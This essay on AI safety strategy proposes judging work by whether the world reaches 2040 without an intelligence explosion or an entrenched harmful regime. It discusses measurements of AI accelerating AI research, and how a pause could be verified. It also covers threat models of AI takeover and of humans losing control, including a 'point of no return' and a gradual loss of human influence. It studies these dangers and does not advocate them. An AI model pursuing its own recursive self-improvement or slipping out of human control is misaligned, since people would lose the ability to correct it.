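# Surviving until a date: reaching a chosen year without an intelligence explosion as a goal for AI safety

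## The proposal and the ideas behind it

Research on AI safety tries to keep advanced AI from causing severe harm. The harms of most concern are existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nobody yet knows how to prevent such a catastrophe permanently, which would be the natural goal for the field, and researchers disagree about what it would take. A more modest alternative is a dated goal, which is to reach a particular year in decent shape and let the people alive then continue the work.

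The proposal is to choose a year, say 2040, and judge every piece of work by how much it raises the chance that the world gets there with no intelligence explosion along the way and no harmful regime in power. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that capability grows far more quickly than it did under human researchers. A harmful regime is a government or ruling group whose hold on power is oppressive and hard to reverse, especially one that AI has helped to entrench. If a campaign for a treaty raises the chance of reaching 2040 without either from 40% to 42%, a funder can compare that gain of two percentage points with what a technical project would have achieved for the same money.

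Named writers have proposed the parts of this goal, but none has proposed it in this form. In 2022 Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued, in the first of a series of posts on AI strategy, that at the margin more alignment researchers (people who work on making AI systems pursue what their designers intend) should turn to "buying time". Their follow-up, *Ways to buy time*, listed projects that might do it. They were already judging work by delay, but they did not set a target year. The AI Futures Project's later *AI 2040*, written by Larsen and five others, recommends delaying superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks) until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the six and a former OpenAI researcher, said in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that the plan's first principle is to prohibit rapid intelligence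 explosions.

The clause about regimes has precedents. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists takeover by AI and takeover by the humans who control it as separate dangers. In *Introducing Plan A*, the essayist Scott Alexander also pairs them, describing the default future as an explosion that ends the world or leaves it under a permanent "techno-oligarchy". A goal that named only one of the two dangers would be too easy to meet in a bad way, since a world dictatorship, for example, could probably stop AI research quite well.

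### From Good's argument to AI that does AI research

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon be far behind.

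This argument doesn't specify how much each machine would improve on the last, or how quickly. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, the successor designs one 5% more capable again, and the percentage keeps halving. The improvements would continue forever, but the total gain would stay below 22%.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the growth of research effort, and their argument doesn't require a machine that outperforms every human at everything. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that the number of equally capable models a given amount of computing power can run grows about 10-fold a year. Together, these make the population of AI workers grow 25-fold a year. This growth hardly matters while AI contributes little to research.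 But if AI effort equalled human effort, with each at 1 unit, then a year later human effort would be 1.04 units and AI effort 25. Total effort would have grown thirteenfold, compared with 4% from human growth alone. They conclude that a century's worth of technological progress could fit into a decade. Some of the extra effort can go into AI research, which completes the feedback loop Good described.

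The loop depends on these trends continuing, but MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect the largest training runs to hit limits on power and other inputs after growing roughly another 10,000-fold.

### Do the returns to research diminish?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts the growth that is supposed to follow. He thinks new ideas get harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Chips kept improving on schedule from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold over that time, and the industry made up the difference with more labour and capital.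 Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, since it lies in the problems themselves.

Thorstad adds that a single bottleneck can limit how much a whole process speeds up. If nine tenths of a process speeds up without limit and one tenth does not speed up at all, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in measures such as chess ratings. This point is weaker than it looks because the chess rating scale is logarithmic, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning.

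A little algebra helps show how strong the fishing argument is. Let *E* be all the research effort that has gone into AI software so far, and let *S* be the software's performance. Suppose *S* grows in proportion to *E*^*r*. Once AI does all the research, new effort arrives at a rate proportional to *S*. To double *S*, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before. But the rate of new effort has also doubled, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

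With *r* = 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, and progress accelerates for as long as the rule holds. With *r* = ½, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and the explosion dies out.

Good ideas become harder to find whether *r* is above or below 1, because one extra unit of effort raises performance by a fraction *r*/*E*, which shrinks as *E* grows. So the record of drugs and transistors cannot settle the question alone. The answer depends on whether *r* is above or below 1 for AI research in particular.

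The evidence here is mixed. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to Thorstad's kind of worry by arguing that doubling research effort has tended to more than double software performance, which puts *r* above 1. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model in November 2026 and found that progress has accelerated, but each unit of it has cost more. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find at a rate that makes an explosion less likely. An *r* above 1 also might not carry over to automated researchers, because past researchers had more and more chips on which to test their ideas, and automated researchers would not have that help if they multiplied faster than the chips.

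In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that AI systems have improved fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, and that AI research has many checkable scores, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Cindy Wu objected that most of the labour goes into defining a score that a system cannot game. Patel answers that real advances show up on many scores at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, began as a way to improve translation and turned out to be good at nearly everything else. Patel expects AI systems that do AI research to make as much progress in a single year as was made between OpenAI's GPT-3 and its GPT-6, a span of about six years.

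Six years of progress in one year, followed by a stall, would be consistent with most of what Thorstad says. He argues against growth that continues over several orders of magnitude, until machines exceed people roughly as people exceed mice, and he allows that diminishing returns may do little to stop research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" past present knowledge. The sceptical case is strongest against the most dramatic kind of intelligence explosion, but a dated goal is also at risk from much milder ones, including a six-year jump that then stalls.

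If Thorstad were also right about the milder versions, the world would reach 2040 without an explosion whatever anyone did. Half of the dated goal would be met automatically, and work to prevent an explosion would not count toward it. The world might still be unsafe. A post from the Future of Life Institute argues that general AI would pose an existential risk even if an explosion were impossible, because people have every incentive to build systems as powerful as they can, as fast as they can.

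### Why a date appeals

Parikh complains in *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* that too few people have a picture of what society should aim for in the near future. A target date of 2040 provides one. It is fourteen years away, a period over which people can plan careers, budgets, treaties and chip factories. They can also work backwards from 2040 to what has to be in place by 2030, which they can't do from a goal like "a good long-term future".

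The extra years are also useful. Kokotajlo said in Axios' *First look* at the 2040 plan that delay "gives society more time to prepare". *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* goes into more detail. If AI that matches people in every area arrives in 2035 or 2045 rather than 2027, the world gets eight to eighteen more years of science, philosophy and institutional design, perhaps with help from AI at about its present level. The benefit should be largest for dangers that nearly everyone would want to deal with once they saw them coming, with catastrophic risks first and concentration of power second. These two dangers roughly match the two clauses of the dated goal.

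The goal is also easy to check. In 2040, people can see whether they got there without an intelligence explosion, whereas experts could disagree for decades about whether anyone has solved alignment. This advantage is smaller than it first seems, because the proposal scores work by how much it changes the probability of success. Reaching 2040 will not show that any given project helped, since no one can rerun history without it, so someone still has to estimate the two percentage points by which a project improved the odds.

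People can also support a date without agreeing on what utopia would be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) illustrates how hard that agreement is to reach. As Thorstad recounts, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it as the Singularity Institute to bring the singularity about sooner, and in 2001 called reaching it as fast as possible "the Interim Meaning of Life". By the time of MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the institute's researchers expected an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone built smarter-than-human AI this decade. If one organisation can change its view of where humanity should be heading this much, a whole field is unlikely to agree on it soon.

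People who disagree about how long alignment will take can still agree on a target year, up to a point. A researcher who thinks the problem needs thirty years of work and one who thinks it needs five can both want to be alive and free in 2040, though the second may see little reason to wait past 2031. But they disagree about what to do if the race cannot be stopped. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) sorts plans into two groups. In one, the world agrees on a pause that lasts for decades if all goes well. In the other, there is no such agreement, so the most careful companies pause only for as long as their lead over less careful rivals allows, use that time for alignment research, and release a superintelligence they hope is aligned just before the rivals catch up. Even if this fallback worked perfectly in 2031, through an intelligence explosion that its makers kept under control, it would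 fail the goal of reaching 2040 without one.

### Dated, conditional and end-state goals

That awkward case shows why the form of a goal matters. A dated goal names a year. *A Narrow Path*, a set of proposals for policymakers, has such a goal in its first phase, which calls for measures strong enough to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years.

A conditional goal means holding back until a stated condition is met, whatever the year. In *The Problem*, MIRI wants nobody to build superintelligence at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can do so without destroying themselves.

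An end-state goal is a goal of bringing the world into a lasting condition from which good outcomes are likely. Aguirre (2025) comes close to one in *Keep the Future Human*, recommending that humanity prevent the development of superintelligence and build other, more useful kinds of AI.

If convincing evidence of safety arrived in 2033, the wait could end under MIRI's conditional goal, while a strict dated goal for 2040 would require everyone to hold off for seven more years. If there were still no such evidence in 2041, the conditional goal would still apply, but the dated goal would have expired. In either case, someone with an end-state goal would ask whether the world's safety was likely to last, and would give little credit for reaching 2040 by luck.

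Actual plans mix the forms. The second phase of *A Narrow Path* is to build international institutions that keep the controls from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry, which partly shifts the goal from reaching a date to maintaining a lasting condition.

### Why the question is live in late 2026

AI now does a growing share of AI research. According to Smith, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in progress at Anthropic. Smith also finds that nearly every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco is about whether to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow or pause progress on purpose. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a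 much better state. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a slowdown, and governments have begun to discuss one. Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, expects full superintelligence in two to three years. He told Tom Reed that the careful answer to when governments should slow the race was some time in the past, but that the useful answer was now.

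## Defining the goal: the explosion, the regime and the year

Anyone who adopts the dated goal has to decide what would count as failing it. In 2040, people could argue over every part of "no intelligence explosion and no harmful regime before 2040", and some of them would stand to gain or lose a great deal of money or power depending on the answer. Each part therefore needs a test that outsiders can apply, preferably one that gives a warning while there is still time to act.

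### Defining an explosion by its speed

To identify an intelligence explosion by its speed, someone has to choose a measure of capability, a past period for comparison, and how many times faster than in that period capability must grow.

METR has tried to measure the speed-up so far. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests of AI systems into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give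 figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer lowers the figure to 1.4.

Few people would call a doubling of speed an explosion. But if a treaty had set its limit at twice the old speed, nobody could say today whether Anthropic had exceeded it.

The answer also depends on when the fast period starts. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares two of Anthropic's estimates from the spring of 2026. If the fast period starts with the model Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it starts with the next version, Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. A test would have to set the period in advance, or each side could pick the start that suits it.

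Progress can also speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, long before AI led much research. Around that time, developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The definition therefore needs to specify what causes the speed-up. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration, which would mean that AI alone has taken Anthropic to about 1.8 times its old speed.

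One workable rule would be that an explosion has happened if AI makes at least five years of progress, at the 2024–25 rate, within any twelve months, and AI's own research accounts for most of the increase. METR's alternative analyses run from about 0.6 to 1.5 times its central estimate. With the same proportional error, a measured speed of five times the 2024–25 rate could be from about three to about eight times that rate. Even the low end is about as high as METR's highest estimate for today. The six-year jump that Patel expects would count as an explosion under this rule, but the progress of 2026 would not.

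The rule still needs a measure of capability that keeps working as AI improves. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that the abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR had found by the spring of 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR's tests could measure. Progress beyond that limit wouldn't show up in the results.

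An index can also overstate what models can do. According to its page *Our latest work*, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office in November 2026, and none met the standard it sets for an employee. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index.

Asking researchers how much AI helps them doesn't solve this. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. But progress also depends on experiments, which use scarce computing power. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guesses that labour has to become about five times faster to double overall progress. It puts the figure from the AI Futures Project's model at about eight, while Anthropic's estimate implies a figure closer to forty. These estimates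 vary too widely for staff surveys to show how close an explosion is.

### Counting the research that AI does

A different approach is to measure how much of the research AI does. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

Anthropic based this figure on about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It sorted the tasks into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but none of it was fully autonomous.

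The company supplied the records and its own model did the rating, which would be a problem for a treaty. An outside body could redo the ratings if it had the records. Converting a share of the work into a speed is harder. By Thorstad's bottleneck arithmetic, if Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate is higher, presumably in part because Claude also helps people with most of the remaining work. Even a very large share might speed up research only slightly if the AI took as long to do its part as people used to.

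Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its successor fully autonomously. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls it a broad spectrum and objects to treating it as either happening or not. At one end, companies have for years used AI to speed up the calculations on their chips and to write code that filters data. At the other, AI would build its successor, which would build the next one, with nobody intervening in the process or understanding it.

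A definition that starts only when AI fully automates AI research would probably come too late. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) warned that AI research could accelerate substantially before that point. This has since happened on a small scale at Anthropic, where the near-doubling came while Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

Amodei suggests setting the limit with a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. An inspector could check compliance without knowing how fast AI was improving. But a company could obey the rule while its progress sped up from one model to the next, so no one could use the rule to determine whether an explosion has happened.

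### Capability milestones

It may be easier to agree on what a system can do than on how fast it is improving. The AI Futures Project uses two capability milestones, which Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best human researchers at AI research and fully automates it. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI can automate nearly all white-collar work. Neither milestone is itself an explosion, and a company could in principle build a Superhuman AI Researcher and never let it work on its own code. But the first milestone is a good warning sign, because it is hard to imagine an explosion without a Superhuman AI Researcher, except in the milder versions where people still set the direction.

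In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The "superhuman gap" is the time from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that this gap is under a year, 50% that it is under four years and 75% that it is under ten.

His "Bostromian superintelligence gap" is the time from AGI to an AI that could, if it had its own labs and factories, deliver a century's worth of technology in one year. He puts the chance that this gap is under two years at 25%, under ten years at 50%, and under fifty years at 75%.

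An explosion could also be defined as a short gap of this kind. If AGI arrived in 2031, AI outclassing the geniuses in 2032 would count as an explosion, but outclassing them in 2041 would not. Unlike a capability index, this definition doesn't require anyone to decide how many points a year is too many. But nobody knows how long a gap is until it closes, so if AGI arrives in 2039, people in 2040 will not know whether they are in the middle of an explosion.

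Politics has also made the vocabulary harder to use. An executive order of September 2026 told US federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" but didn't change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). If a law against "Super Intelligence" used the word this way, it would cover all AI, including spam filters. A treaty would do better to describe abilities than to rely on the word.

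### Who could tell

Judging whether any definition has been met can be hard, even with good access to a company. METR had about as much access to a leading AI company as any outsider has had, yet Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also says that much of this evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organizations are unsure how to combine it.

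METR and Anthropic have already disagreed over a threshold. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, has written that Anthropic seems to have crossed the line for "dramatic acceleration", as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

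People without inside access know much less. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could believe the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump at Mythos, but that scores from unreleased models rule this out. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, concludes that it may be hard to detect an intelligence explosion or to rule one out in advance, partly because people with different views of how AI research works would interpret the same new data differently.

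Inspectors can check the clause about an explosion only if they can see unreleased models and internal records. Without that access, anyone reporting in 2040 could say only that nobody outside the companies had noticed an explosion.

### A century in a decade without a feedback loop

Even if inspectors get their access and confirm that AI is not speeding up AI research, technology could still advance rapidly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could deliver a century of technological progress in a decade, and this argument does not depend on a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI with no extra hardware.

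MacAskill and Moorhouse first estimate how much research effort this would take. Ten times the progress takes far more than ten times the effort, because ideas get harder to find and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. By their figures, effort would have to rise about 21.5-fold to make progress ten times faster immediately. Keeping up that pace for ten years would then require effort to grow by 40% a year, a further 29-fold increase. The total increase is a little over 600-fold, which is roughly a doubling every year for the decade.

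They then ask how much research effort AI might supply. In their conservative scenario, AI's total research effort matches humanity's just when power shortages stop training runs from growing, and no software feedback loop starts. Each year, the computing power for running AI still doubles, and better algorithms make AI 2.5 times as efficient to run. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. They calculate that this is enough for more than 300 years of progress at today's rate.

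The argument is weakest on experiments, because more thinking can't replace a four-year drug trial. MacAskill and Moorhouse try a version of their model in which extra researchers help less and less because experiments have to happen one after another. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises technological growth to 19.6% a year, above the 15% needed for a tenfold speed-up. That version leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they concede that the case is no longer clear when it is included. They still expect a century of progress in a decade, because mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance without many experiments, and because AI could plan the remaining ones extremely well. The 300-year figure is probably too high, but even a tenth of it would be 30 years of progress in ten.

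They illustrate the danger by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its speed. The first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis.

If a treaty banned AI from AI research but let it do chemistry and biology, the world could reach 2040 without an intelligence explosion but with several decades' worth of new weapons. If the goal also ruled out fast technological progress in general, it would cover this case, but a sudden run of cancer cures would then count as a failure. A cap on how capable AI may become is a better fit, since the argument starts from AI that matches human researchers.

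### What counts as a harmful regime

The second clause covers at least three dangers that need different tests: rule by AI, a seizure of power by a small group, and an autocracy that uses AI to entrench itself.

For AI, a useful test is Alexander's "point of no return", after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. The AI might be strong enough to eliminate them at once, or it might run so much of the government and economy that people could no longer coordinate to change course. It could reach this point without wanting to eliminate anyone. Alexander estimates a 20% chance that the first AIs past that point would want to eliminate humanity, given current safety efforts. In the other 80% of cases, people would depend on the goodwill of systems they couldn't overrule. If the goal is meant to leave the people of 2040 free to continue the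 work, those cases should count as failures too, even if nobody is suffering and the loss of control can't be dated to a particular day.

A seizure of power by a few people would be easier to recognise. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak describes how AI could help them do it. Governments depend on staff who can leak, resign or refuse an order, and AI agents would do none of these things. Courts and legislatures have also adopted AI more slowly than the executive branch they are supposed to restrain.

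Alexander is less worried. A plot inside a company would need the chief executive, members of the alignment team and the security staff to conspire, and such conspiracies are rare. He finds the government version scarier but thinks the US public would have many chances to stop it, and that a secure dictator in a very rich world would have little reason to be brutal. Barak would still call that a bad future, since he rejects rule by a small unelected group even when everyone is materially well off. If the definition requires oppression, it excludes Alexander's mild dictator, unless being unable to vote him out counts as oppression. People who adopt the goal would have to decide whether it does. Counting it is safer, since a ruler nobody can remove may not stay mild.

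Several countries have oppressive governments that have lasted for generations. If any one of them counts as an entrenched autocracy, the world already fails the test set for 2040. The clause on entrenched autocracy makes more sense if it covers only regimes that dominate the world, or great powers whose AI could let them do so.

That raises the question of who judges. Barak thinks a world dominated by China would not be free unless China's government changed. The Chinese government, which would have to sign any serious treaty, would not accept that definition of failure. The clause may be usable by a foundation deciding on grants but impossible to write into a treaty. The parties to a treaty would have to settle for something narrower, such as a promise that neither will use AI to overthrow the other.

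A bad government that people can still remove should not count as the kind of regime the goal rules out. The clause exists to protect people's ability to correct mistakes, and they would be using that ability if they voted out an unpopular government in 2041. It is hard to tell beforehand whether a government will remain removable, because it may hold elections on schedule while AI systems take over its tax inspections, policing and surveillance. A reasonable test is how likely the government would be to leave office within ten years if most citizens wanted it to go. Forecasters could estimate that probability, though they would disagree.

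### When one clause works against the other

Preventing an explosion may require someone to inspect data centres, track chips and monitor researchers' work. Barak warns that very intrusive verification of this kind could concentrate power. He sees a broader conflict between control (keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands) and distribution (spreading it widely so that nobody can dominate everyone else).

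Enforcement can carry a considerable political risk and still improve the odds of meeting the goal. Suppose that without enforcement the chance of an explosion before 2040 is 50% and the chance of a harmful regime is 10%. If the two are independent, the chance of meeting the goal is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. If enforcement cuts the chance of an explosion to 20%, it improves on that unless it raises the chance of a harmful regime above about 44%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the two failures are equally bad, which someone who expects an explosion to kill everyone would not accept.

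The conflict already shapes the debate about a pause. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which in effect risks the first clause for the sake of the second. Lifland would pause AI research at once and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

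Barak proposes keeping restrictions narrow and aiming them at specific, measurable risks. He was also pleasantly surprised that the AI Futures Project's plan for 2040 combines a slowdown with full transparency about research and wide access to AI, both of which spread power. Alexander thinks a good pause would have the United States and China monitor each other's data centres, which would involve far fewer people than having police watch every programmer.

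Narrow rules aren't always less intrusive, though. Barak points out that if some AI work stays legal, inspectors have to tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable, and training a new model from running an old one. A ban on all large data centres would be cruder but might need less inspection.

How intrusive enforcement has to be also depends on how long it lasts. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, training a model that requires a huge data centre today would take about 1/59,000 of the computation in ten years' time. Slower research would slow this decline but not end it. Alexander doubts that a complete stop could last, because small groups beyond the reach of either government could eventually race ahead. Inspectors might therefore need to watch only a few hundred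 buildings in 2028, but a great many smaller computers in 2045. The two clauses are fairly compatible if the chosen date is near, but become much less so as it gets later.

### Which year

One way to choose the year is to start from forecasts. Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, assuming no nuclear war and no international pause. Linear interpolation between the last two figures gives about a 64% chance by 2040, so the world would have more than a one-in-three chance of reaching 2040 without an explosion even if nobody tried to prevent one. Others expect much faster progress. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and could come close to automating it fully by the end of that year.

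Forecasts can rule out a year that is too easy to reach, but they are a poor basis for choosing the exact date because they keep changing. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz, and METR then found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. A target that changed with every such report would lose its value for planning.

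The political calendar provides fixed dates to aim for. Seth Herd (2026), in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, argues that, according to careful forecasts, much of the chance of very powerful AI arriving falls within the 2029 to 2033 US presidential term. A president who took the danger seriously could slow development considerably without waiting for Congress. Herd expects every candidate to sound cautious about AI by the general election, so voters would make the real choice in the primaries. On this view, the goal should be to reach January 2029 with a president who is worried about AI, and then to reach 2033.

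Commenters on the post doubt that AI will decide many primary votes. One points to polls in which about a third of voters name the economy as their top concern and 7% name immigration, while AI doesn't appear. Another looked at the candidates that prediction markets favour and found none who clearly cared about extinction and would clearly avoid an arms race. Herd replies that opinion can change very quickly, as it did just before the COVID lockdowns, but concedes that his argument depends on AI becoming more prominent. Even if he is right, the electoral calendar only sets the date when a new decision-maker takes office in one country, and the world may still be unsafe when that person's term ends.

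The remaining option is to estimate how long the safety work will take and choose the year accordingly. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low requires many years of slowdown, and he does not believe anyone is a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. The time needed for safety work is the best reason to choose a year as late as 2040 over 2029 or 2033, since the purpose of waiting is to get that work done. It is also the hardest reason to turn into a date, because nobody knows how much work is left.

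A sensible compromise is to base the main date on the safety work and use elections as checkpoints. 2040 is then a reasonable choice, but so are 2037 and 2043, and it would be a mistake to let much depend on which one is chosen.

### Six worlds in 2040

The table below applies the wording to six invented worlds to show what it misses. Here, "explosion" means AI rapidly improving AI, and "harmful regime" means an oppressive ruling group that people can't remove.

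| The world in 2040 | Does it meet the goal as worded? | Should it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden explosion.** In 2039 a company's unreleased models improved each other for eight months. Nobody outside has found out. | No, but everyone would record a success. | No |
| **Slow loss of human influence.** AI improved steadily. It now runs most firms and ministries, and people couldn't take the work back if they tried. | Yes | No |
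| **Catastrophe from another cause.** In 2036 an engineered virus killed most of humanity. | Yes | No |
| **Safe explosion one year early.** In 2039, after international inspectors agreed that the evidence of safety was strong, a public project let AI improve itself. It went well and people remain in charge. | No | Yes |
| **Fast science without self-improvement.** A treaty keeps AI out of AI research. AI does most other research, and dozens of governments have new weapons that nobody can defend against. | Yes | No |
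| **Bad but removable government.** A large democracy has an abusive government that will probably lose next year's election. | Yes | Yes |

The wording gives the wrong answer in four of the six cases. The virus case is easy to fix by adding to the goal that most people must be alive and their institutions working. This addition matters in practice. Alexander guesses that a 30-year pause would carry a 5% chance of humanity destroying itself with bioweapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through broader social decline. Spread evenly over the period, that comes to about 7% by 2040. With the addition, work to prevent pandemics and nuclear war would count toward the goal.

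The slow loss of human influence is harder to deal with because it has no clear date and each step may be popular at the time. Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, the cause will most likely be a "hot mess" of several problems that add up, as alliances and an assassination did before the First World War. If he is right, the two clauses leave out the most likely kind of failure. The goal could require that people still be able to switch off or replace the AI systems that run important institutions, and governments could test this with drills, as hospitals test their backup generators. That would catch some of the problem, though a drill can't show whether people would dare to act in a real case.

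The goal of reaching 2040 without an intelligence explosion needs an exception for cases where there is strong, agreed evidence that an explosion would be safe. Lifland's version of the goal, to prevent dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, already allows for this. But that version is conditional, and adding the exception to a dated goal makes it largely conditional too. The year 2040 would then matter only if there were still no such evidence by then.

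## Philosophical arguments: a near date and a lasting good state

Even with that exception, the dated goal covers only the next fourteen years. Many people worry about existential catastrophe because of what would be lost over thousands or millions of years, so aiming at 2040 may seem odd for them. Whether it is odd depends on the more general question of whether someone who cares about the far future should aim at something close or at a condition that lasts.

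### The case for a near target

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule called Maxipok, short for maximising the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He wrote in 2003 that for utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", as MacAskill and Guive Assadi recall in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought. Bostrom has also called Maxipok a rule of thumb at best.

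People can follow this rule without knowing what a good future looks like. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who researches long-term strategy, explains why that matters by describing the future as covered by fog that thickens with distance. The planning horizon is the furthest point for which people can make specific plans, usually less than twenty years away. The foresight horizon is the point beyond which they can hardly predict the effects of their actions. He puts it at about a thousand years away, perhaps much less.

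People seem unable to improve most things about the year 10,000 except by luck, but a few conditions are stable enough to predict that far ahead. If humanity dies out in 2035, nobody will be alive in the year 10,000, whatever else happens in between. So one sound way to help the far future is to avoid permanent disasters during the period that people can foresee.

The year 2040 is inside the planning horizon for now, but Cotton-Barratt warns that both horizons could move closer if technology speeds up. If a decade brought a century's worth of change, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could, a planning horizon of twenty years might shrink to two. An intelligence explosion would then end people's ability to plan for 2040 long before that year arrived, which is another reason to prevent it.

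A dated goal is still narrower than Maxipok, which treats a catastrophe in 2041 as no better than one in 2039. Suppose a treaty stops companies from training larger models until 2040 but lets them stockpile chips for the day it expires. The treaty raises the chance of reaching 2040 safely from 40% to 50%, but it cuts the chance of surviving the years after that from 50% to 30%. The overall chance of survival falls from 20% to 15%. Someone following Maxipok would therefore reject a treaty that someone who cared only about reaching 2040 would sign.

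### Why survival is not enough

Cotton-Barratt accepts the argument for avoiding catastrophe but thinks it leaves out a great deal, because a future without catastrophe can still be only fine when it could have been great. He thinks that if the future is great, it will almost certainly be because people had a good way of reflecting on where to go and then went there. Avoiding catastrophe in the foreseeable future is necessary for this but not sufficient.

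Avoiding catastrophe permanently is necessary for a great future but not sufficient, and a world that reaches 2040 has avoided it for only fourteen years. Avoiding an intelligence explosion isn't strictly necessary either, since an explosion could go well. Reaching 2040 without one is therefore a proxy goal, which is useful if whatever helps the world get there also tends to leave it in a good position afterwards.

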